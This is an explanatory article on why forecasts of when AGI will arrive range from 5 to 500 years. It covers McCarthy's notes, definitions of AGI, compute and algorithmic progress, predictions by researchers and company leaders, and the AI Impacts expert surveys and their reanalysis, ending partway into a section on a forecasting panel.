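# How many years until AGI: why estimates run from 5 to 500, and what algorithmic progress has to do with it

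## Where the range of 5 to 500 years comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. The founders of AI research made it their goal in the 1950s, and people have been forecasting its arrival ever since without agreeing on a date. They disagree because they define AGI differently, use different forecasting methods, and have different views on whether the date depends mainly on faster and more plentiful computers or on better methods for using them.

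John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, gave one of the widest estimates. In a file dated 30 December 1972, he drafted notes to justify continued support for AI, and for his own Stanford project in particular, from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He thought nobody could say definitely how far the field was from human-level intelligence, because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. It was clear to him that "some major stroke of genius" was needed, and possibly more than one. Success might come within a few years of that breakthrough, or it might require many discoveries, one after another. He concluded that all anyone could say was "between five years and five hundred years".

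The same reasoning can yield both ends of the range. For example, if AGI needed one discovery, made next year, and then four years of engineering, it would arrive in five years. If it needed ten discoveries, each made fifty years after the last, it would take 500. McCarthy didn't know how many discoveries were missing or how long each would take, and later forecasters built a probability model on these two unknowns.

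This argument does not involve hardware. McCarthy did not think that slow machines were holding the field back. He wrote that machines already did much better than people at tasks that needed only mechanisms researchers understood. Elsewhere in the notes, he credited the agency's money with the first proper research machines and expected the speed and memory of computers to multiply the value of human-level programs once they existed.

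A second memorandum makes it less likely that McCarthy gave a wide range just to avoid committing to a deadline while asking DARPA for money. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) set out to describe the field "independent of the problem of support", and in it he took the same view: nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a substantial chance of producing it by a given time. He thought this was about as hard as using DNA to design an artificial animal that would have specified properties and breed true. He also distinguished goals within "development range", which an engineer can schedule, from those outside it. Machine vision useful to industry was probably within range, but he placed human-level vision, and human-level AI in general, outside it.

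McCarthy had once been more hopeful. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled thinking that a group of smart people at Dartmouth College could make substantial progress in the summer of 1956, and he called that idea "very much over optimistic". Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, cites an account that the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote 25 years after the event, which says that McCarthy founded the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If Moravec's account is right, McCarthy went from ten years to "five to five hundred" after less than a decade of work on the problem.

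McCarthy's estimate hardly changed after that. His slides for a lecture at Stanford on 23 March 2004 (McCarthy, 2004; announced in Sinderson, 2004, *Towards Human-level AI*) said of when human-level AI would come: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Counted from 1972, that range runs from 1977 to 2472. Counted from 2004, it runs from 2009 to 2504, so both ends had moved 32 years later after 32 years of research. This time he also considered hardware. He asked whether more of the same would be enough, listing another factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more facts in Cyc (a hand-built database of common sense) and bigger neural nets. He answered "No" and said the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

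McCarthy (2007) went further in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, giving his opinion that computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, "if only we knew how to program them". On that view, the hardware for AGI existed by about 1977, and only the ideas have been missing since. It also follows that money and planning can help only to a limited extent. Notes from a July 2006 symposium by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2006) record that he proposed fellowships for young researchers working on their own, rather than research programmes recommended by committees, and said that one in twenty of these researchers would "break through".

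But McCarthy's own account of chess shows how hardware could matter. In the 2007 article, he wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player uses, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He thought IBM's Deep Blue did many millions of times as much calculation as it would have needed if its designers had understood the game the way people do. He deplored this as a scientist, but it is good news for forecasters, because chess programs succeeded without the missing insight, and growth in computing power is much easier to project than new insights. The main disagreement between forecasts that follow McCarthy and forecasts based on computing power is whether general intelligence resembles chess in this respect.

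### What counts as AGI

In 1972 McCarthy had in mind programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans. Later definitions set different standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asks for a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition, among others, on the grounds that it leaves out physical tasks such as walking and uses humans as the standard, even though their own abilities are not truly general.

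Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and gave each a weight of 10 percent. A system that scores 100 percent is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A score of 57 percent doesn't mean that 57 percent of the years to AGI have passed, because the equal weights are a choice and the last missing ability may be the hardest. The test also leaves out motor skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100 percent and still be unable to do many jobs.

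Other schemes measure different things. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) treats intelligence as a continuum with stages, so forecasters have to pick a threshold before they can give an arrival date. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, builds on "Levels of AGI" with a taxonomy of the human abilities that an AGI should match. The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, which a machine could lack even if it performed superbly at everything it had practised.

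*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions it considers, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing, skill acquisition or staged schemes like DeepMind's did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it settles it. Still, two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI can differ by years because one is predicting when AI will pass a test and the other when it will change the labour market. Surveys of researchers often avoid the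 word AGI and ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which AI researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute can grow because chips get faster, but also because a company buys more chips or runs them for longer, so a forecast based on compute depends partly on how much companies will spend.

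Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer works through huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and gradually changes those numbers to improve the results. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A company must pay for training, which is expensive, before anybody can use the model. Inference adds a cost with every use, and that cost rises when the model works through a problem at length before answering.

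Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or training data that lets a system reach the same ability with less compute or gain new abilities. Researchers often express savings in compute as an efficiency multiplier, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs to match it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this number.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. Two years later it trains another with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much, using methods that need only a fifth of the compute to match the old results. The multiplier is 5, so the new model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times that of the first model. To match it with the old methods the company would have needed fifty times the original compute. Because the two factors multiply, one divides the credit by comparing their logarithms:

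log 10 / log 50 ≈ 0.59 and log 5 / log 50 ≈ 0.41

Physical compute accounts for about 59 percent of this imaginary advance and better methods for about 41 percent.

That calculation works only if the old method could eventually have reached the same result. McCarthy's stroke of genius is a discovery that makes possible what earlier methods could not do at any practical scale. It has no usable multiplier, because there is no earlier compute requirement to compare with the new one. A milder problem arises when a new method saves little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, because its multiplier then depends on the size of the run. In that case, hardware and algorithms no longer make separate contributions to the date, so the division into 59 and 41 percent is no longer valid.

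### How to read a forecast

McCarthy gave two endpoints and attached no probabilities to them. Most later forecasters assign probabilities to many possible years and report a few percentiles. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which they give it a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance.

Expert survey results cited by Aguilera Briones give HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. "Experts expect HLMI in 2047" would be a poor summary, because the results also imply a 50 percent chance that it arrives later or never. If HLMI has not arrived by 2027, that would not refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. We can judge a forecaster only over many forecasts, by checking whether about a tenth of the events given a 10 percent chance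 happened.

A forecast's range usually extends much further on the late side than the early side, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could always take another decade. A forecaster who gives more than a 10 percent chance to "never" cannot name a 90th percentile year. So two people can share a median and still disagree badly about what to prepare for.

Verbal forecasts translate only roughly into this form. At a conference at Dartmouth in July 2006, McCarthy called human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. "Likely" implies a median before 2056, and "not assured" implies a real chance of a later date. His forecast is much more informative than a range of 5 to 500 years and is consistent with it.

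### AI in December 2026

In 1972 McCarthy listed chess among the tasks that programs could do only to a limited extent; by 2007, he noted, they played it at grandmaster level. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Aguilera Briones gives 24 percent as the best score of a competition entry in 2025 on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which people find easy. Test scores go out of date quickly, so this figure and GPT-5's 57 percent describe the systems of 2025, not those of December 2026.

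All of these systems use the bigger neural nets that McCarthy dismissed in 2004. They also use network designs and training methods that nobody had then, so their success does not by itself show that he was wrong about the need for new ideas.

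## Predictions by individual researchers and company leaders

By late 2026, the people who build AI disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, as well as about when it would. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified as AGI, saying "I think we're there" but leaving readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He was vaguer elsewhere in the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

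OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company could have an AGI-level system for internal use by the end of 2026, according to ZN.ua's Ukrainian news report *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. On a podcast released on 6 December, he also said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", but he gave no year for it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, describes the singularity as the point where AI advances too fast for people to control or understand.

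Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave three different estimates in 2026, according to the Chinese news article *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field with predictions for the following year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine, and the last reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had ruled out AGI in both 2026 and 2027 in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*. He doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but Brockman and Benaich both did within a year.

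Several predictions from 2025 also put AGI only a few years away. Longterm Wiki summarises an article from early that year in which Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both say AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026. Ben Goertzel, who leads an AGI project, gave IT Brief UK a best guess of 2027 or 2028. A reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes an essay about Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027, but also a podcast on which the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AGI is still 30 years away.

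People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list, records many of the best-known predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who wrote the Open Philanthropy review, tracked down the original publications to read early predictions in context. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2017) gathered the views of ten technologists.

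| Who and when | What they predicted | Date given | Years ahead | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, mathematician, 1950 | Computers whose answers people cannot tell from a human's | 2000 | 50 | Missed | *Timeline of AI timelines* |
| I. J. Good, mathematician, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | 13–30 | Missed | Muehlhauser |
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 (also 1960) | Machines able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | 20 | Missed | *Timeline of AI timelines* |
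| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any person in all intellectual work, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | 35 | Missed | Muehlhauser |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | About 25–30 | Missed | Muehlhauser |
| Good, 1970 | The same machine as in 1965 | 1984–2004 | 14–34 | Missed | Muehlhauser |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | 22 | Missed | *Timeline of AI timelines* |
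| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher, 2017 | Cheap devices with a brain's raw computing power | "Soon" | None given | Too vague to score | IEEE Spectrum |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor, 2017 | Computers match people where people are still better | 2029 | 12 | Open | IEEE Spectrum |
| Marcus, 2017 | Machines read and reason about new situations as fluently as people | 2037–2067 | 20–50 | Disputed | IEEE Spectrum |
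| Robin Hanson, economist, 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | About 2117, or 2217–2417 | About 100, or 200–400 | Open | IEEE Spectrum |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist, 2017 | Machines as intelligent and as conscious as people | Well after 2117 | Well over 100 | Open | IEEE Spectrum |
| Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, 2021 | AI that transforms science and the economy | 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | 15 and about 40 | Open | *Timeline of AI timelines* |
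| Musk, 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 7 | Open | *Timeline of AI timelines* |
| Musk, 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2026 | 3 | Disputed | *Timeline of AI timelines* |
| Richard Socher, AI entrepreneur | AGI, on two definitions | Two ranges | 3–5, or 10–200 | Open | – |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI could surpass human intelligence | 2026 | About 1 | Disputed | Longterm Wiki |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AGI | Early 2027 | About 2 | Open | 80,000 Hours |
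| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | AGI | About 2055 | 30 | Open | 80,000 Hours |
| Marcus, late 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | 2028 at the earliest | More than 2 | Disputed | Marcus |
| Goertzel, for 2026 | The breakthrough to AGI | 2027–2028 | 1–2 | Open | IT Brief UK |
| Altman, 2026 | An AGI-level system inside OpenAI | End of 2026 | Under 1 | Disputed | ZN.ua |
| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI | Already here | 0 | Disputed | Constantin |
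| Hassabis, October 2026 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 2028–2029 | 2–3 | Open | 澎湃新闻 |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | About 1 | Open | State of AI Report |

### Different questions behind the dates

The 2017 answers run from "soon" to four centuries, which is nearly McCarthy's whole range. IEEE Spectrum asked when we would have "computers as capable as the brain", but people interpreted that differently, so Schmidhuber and Brooks could both be right. Schmidhuber was talking about hardware, and estimated that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. Brooks changed the question to include consciousness as well as intelligence, and thought that even a machine on a par with a dog might take 50 to 100 years.

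Hanson expected AGI within a century or so if engineers learned to copy a working brain in software, and in two to four centuries if they did not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought machines would soon match the brain's computing power, but that "the advance of algorithms is harder to predict". He still found it credible that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, with great uncertainty in both directions.

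Socher gives two estimates, 3 to 5 years and 10 to 200 years, because he uses two definitions of AGI. OpenAI also has more than one definition. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically ...", while Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A model could meet the second definition by reasoning better than most people and still fail the first because it cannot do most jobs from start to finish. Brockman's claim is easier to defend under the second definition.

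In *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*, a French news report, Altman admits that he expected very rapid economic disruption once OpenAI had GPT-4, in 2023, and that it did not happen. He blames the inertia of the economy, not the technology. If he is right, forecasters who define AGI by its effect on jobs should expect it some years after machines become capable, and that delay has little to do with algorithms or hardware.

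### How optimistic the early researchers were

Muehlhauser finds that people commonly exaggerate how optimistic early AI researchers were, though he agrees that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. Sceptics often argue that AI's founders promised human-level machines within a generation and failed, so we have good reason to discount anyone who promises them now.

One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. A few lines later, Simon wrote that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as handling rough terrain, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he had anything like HLMI in mind. But Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them by the least, even if machines are better at everything. The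 passage shows that he did not expect mass unemployment, but it does not qualify his technical claim, which was wrong. His 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was also wrong, since it took forty.

The evidence against Minsky is weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggesting that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely manage straight corridors, could roam the moon for months. Minsky recalled in the 1990s that he had shared McCarthy's view, which he remembered as an estimate of four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, so he may have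 been less cautious when he wrote in 1967 than he later remembered.

Good's forecasts are harder to excuse because he published numbers. In 1959 he guessed that AGI was 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, if it arrived within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had slipped by about 15 years since 1959, so he put AGI further away in 1970 than he had 11 years earlier. Hassabis, by contrast, shortened his forecast in 2026, moving the latest date in his range from 2031 to 2029 in about six months.

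Some of Good's contemporaries were much more cautious. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. He expected people and computers to do their best work together in the 15 years before then, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". McCarthy gave almost the same range in his notes of December 1972. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer, and that designing one could take "very penetrating insights".

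Most early papers on AI gave no dates. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. If so, the surviving predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was. He knows of only three individual forecasts published from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. Experts did not, then, predict decade after decade that AGI was twenty years away. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks.

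### How past predictions compare

A few famous failures are too small a sample to judge whether predictions in general are informative. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses a larger collection. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong and colleagues reduced each of these 95 to a single median year and looked for patterns.

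Predicted dates did not draw closer together over the decades, as they should have if forecasters had been learning from progress in AI. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the dates typically lie from their average, was 26 years overall, 26 for experts and 27 for non-experts. These figures leave out predictions beyond 2100, so the full spread was wider.

More than a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts both favoured this interval, and so did the people whose predicted dates had passed by 2012. If people expect AI in about twenty years whether they are writing in 1965 or 2005, their predictions are weak evidence of how far away it is. Armstrong and colleagues tested one popular explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no evidence for it.

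Armstrong and colleagues think we should expect poor predictions, given research on when experts judge well. Experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but someone who forecasts AGI gets one attempt and may wait decades for the result. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which yields to more work and resources and which managers can often schedule, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had then resisted proof for more than a century. They asked how anyone could predict when someone would solve it. If AGI depends on insight, as McCarthy believed, its date is just as hard to predict.

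Credentials did not make predictions much more accurate either. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference came from leading scientists with a sensible plan that divided the problem well. Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its time, but it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who mocked the field in 1965, correctly expected its optimism to fade because of the ambiguity of language and the importance of context. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report and also thought it was largely right, for roughly the right reasons.

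The finding that forecasts do not converge is based on a narrow sample. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a collection that began at the same institute, and about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through other networks, such as machine learning researchers, might have found different dates. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the predictions published up to 2012, but it is weaker evidence of what the whole field believed.

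The company leaders of 2025 and 2026 also don't follow the habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Their dates in the table all lie within five years, so they will soon find out whether they are right. They also get more feedback than Good or Simon did, because they can compare each new model with what they expected of it. But that feedback is about the next model, and they still have to judge how many more it will take to reach AGI.

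### Who gains from an early or a late date

The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that AI company leaders have reasons to name early dates, since they are likely to be believers already and want to promote their work and raise money. It still gives their views some weight because they know the next generation of systems best and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, but perhaps by only a few years.

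ZN.ua reported Altman's end-of-2026 claim alongside executive departures, cybersecurity problems and the loss of OpenAI's lead. Brockman spoke at a product launch. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once included a contractual trigger tied to AGI, but Brockman told reporters that this no longer applied. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use without contractual consequences. This plausibly explains why Brockman might use the term, but it doesn't establish whether Astra meets a given definition of AGI. A sales motive explains Altman's December remarks less well, because Sanders reports that he also called for limits on how fast and how far AI may go in improving itself, which would constrain his own company.

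Benaich also has a stake. He says in *State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. Unlike most forecasters, he publishes his track record. The State of AI Report grades its own 69 predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A prediction can count as a miss because it came true late. For example, the 2021 report predicted that Anthropic would establish itself within a year as a third pole of AGI research, which it did, but only after the year had passed.

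We can learn little from this record about "AGI 2027", because the other predictions name events that can be checked. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary, compares it with the previous year's prediction that a major retailer would make more than 5 percent of its online sales through AI shopping agents. Agents bought things, but nobody showed that a retailer had reached 5 percent, so the prediction could be marked wrong. "AGI 2027" comes with no definition and no calculation. The report does include evidence of speed. By Anthropic's internal measure, the share of its model research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Lee objects that nothing connects this speed to AGI by a particular year. He allows that leaving out a definition may be honest when nobody agrees on one, but it also means that both sides will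 be able to say in December 2027 that they were right.

Sceptics also have interests of their own. When Brooks put human-level machines centuries away in 2017, he was chairman of Rethink Robotics, and in the same interview he predicted that most baby boomers would have robotic devices at home within 20 years. A forecast that AGI is remote and useful robots are near suits someone who sells robots. Marcus has a public reputation as a critic to protect. He has also long favoured "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with older rule-based methods, and he expects more work on them. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct, but such self-assessments can be unreliable. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's old predictions, they held up surprisingly well, yet Kurzweil's own scoring of them proved very inaccurate.

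Goertzel is developing an alternative to current language models, yet he expects the breakthrough by 2028. He told IT Brief UK that continuing to scale current models probably won't produce AGI. He put his hopes in other methods, including work by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on systems that model the world, and Goertzel's own project, Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. Marcus also thinks the field needs new methods, but he expects them to take longer.

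## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

People who publish a date for AGI are a self-selected group, and many of them have something to sell. A survey collects answers to the same question from hundreds of people, including some who would never have volunteered one, so it better represents what a field believes, though the field may be wrong.

The earliest known survey dates from 1972, the year of McCarthy's "five to five hundred" estimate. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked computer scientists how far away human-level AI was. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) reports that the median of the 63 answers was 50 years. Michie seems to have offered only about five options, so someone who thought 35 years may have rounded up. Even so, the group was no more optimistic than later ones, since most surveys up to 2015 had medians of 30 to 40 years. The Machine Intelligence Research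 Institute's collection of published predictions has only eleven others from before 1980, so Michie's survey is better evidence of what computer scientists thought in the early 1970s. It supports Muehlhauser's view that people exaggerate how optimistic they were, although they were still too optimistic, since their median year, 2022, passed without AGI.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked nearly identical questions of researchers who publish at top AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, respectively.

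In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked separately about two forms of human-level AI. One was HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and the other was full automation of labor, the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

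The combined forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. For full automation of labor, the chance was 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116.

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Shifts this large in one year show that the dates were never firm. The journal version of the paper, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so an unusual mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the result.

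AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with a title describing advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then the answers were 21 months old, and AI progress was about to outpace one of the forecasts about mathematics.

The 2023 survey also addressed whether hardware or ideas matter more, by asking respondents to imagine that the previous decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, cheaper computing, work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. The differences were modest, however, and Grace and colleagues read the results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing drives nearly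 all AI progress. So many people answered 0 or 100 percent that some had probably misunderstood the question. Still, the researchers surveyed did not, on the whole, share McCarthy's view that ideas were the main thing holding AI back, at least for that decade.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. Respondents to the survey put it 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation in the 2016 survey were 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and 200 years for 90 percent.

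Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only people who answered the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the other question had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have made full automation seem harder. "Occupation" may also suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does, or respondents may have imagined employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction not to.

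That last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, states that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording contradicts. Language models drafted most of the report and human researchers checked it, but the error remained, so some hurried survey respondents probably made it too.

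Respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations as the last to be automated (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). AI researchers seem to have found it hard to imagine a machine doing work like their own, but three years later AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents received probabilities and gave years ("When will there be a 50 percent chance?"). The other half received years and gave probabilities ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). The first group's combined forecast for HLMI reached 50 percent after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Nobody knows which version gets better answers, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, which produced the headline date of 2047.

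The raw answers reanalysed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) let us compare three reasons why survey dates vary: question wording, disagreement between people, and each person's own uncertainty. Among respondents who supplied years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10 percent chance, 20 years for a 50 percent chance and 50 years for a 90 percent chance, so a typical respondent's own uncertainty covered about 45 years. Disagreement between people was about as large, with the middle 70 percent of answers for a 50 percent chance running from 7 to 50 years. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the median answer for a 50 percent chance rose from 20 years to 70.

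Answers to this survey span McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years. Of the respondents asked when full automation would be 90 percent likely, at least 15 percent answered 500 years or more.

### How averaging changes the result

Thousands of answers must be combined to produce a single date, and averaging the years works badly because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for full automation it was about 784,000 years.

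Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities instead. Each respondent had supplied three points, for example a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's points to get a probability for every year, then averaged the curves year by year. The combined forecast reaches 50 percent in 2047.

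A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but the probability under the fitted curve was 99.98 percent. Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that passes through all three points, but the overall result changed little because the errors affect individuals more than the group.

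Replacing the mean with the median changes the result much more. If five experts give full automation by 2060 a chance of 1, 2, 5, 60 and 95 percent, the mean is about 33 percent and the median is 5 percent. A few people confident of early automation raise the mean for early years, and a few firm sceptics lower it for late years. Their extreme answers have little effect on the median, so its curve starts lower, climbs faster and ends higher.

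Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks with those about occupations, reasoning that they cover much the same thing. The table compares the result with that of the original method.

| Question | How the curves were combined | 20 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 80 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (full automation of labor) | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
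| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 in the middle row differs slightly from the published 2116. The last column varies far more, from 2103 to 2843, although all three rows use answers from the same survey.

The 2073 date should not replace 2047 as the experts' true view, because Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience. The range of opinion is more informative than either date. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or occupations at 1 to 60 percent by 2048 and 25 to 100 percent by 2103. Many respondents were almost certain that full automation would happen by 2080 or 2100, and many others were almost certain that it would not, so an average in the middle describes few of them. Adamczewski found that the press and other writers reported the HLMI date far more often than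 the one for full automation, so most readers have seen only the earlier forecast.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

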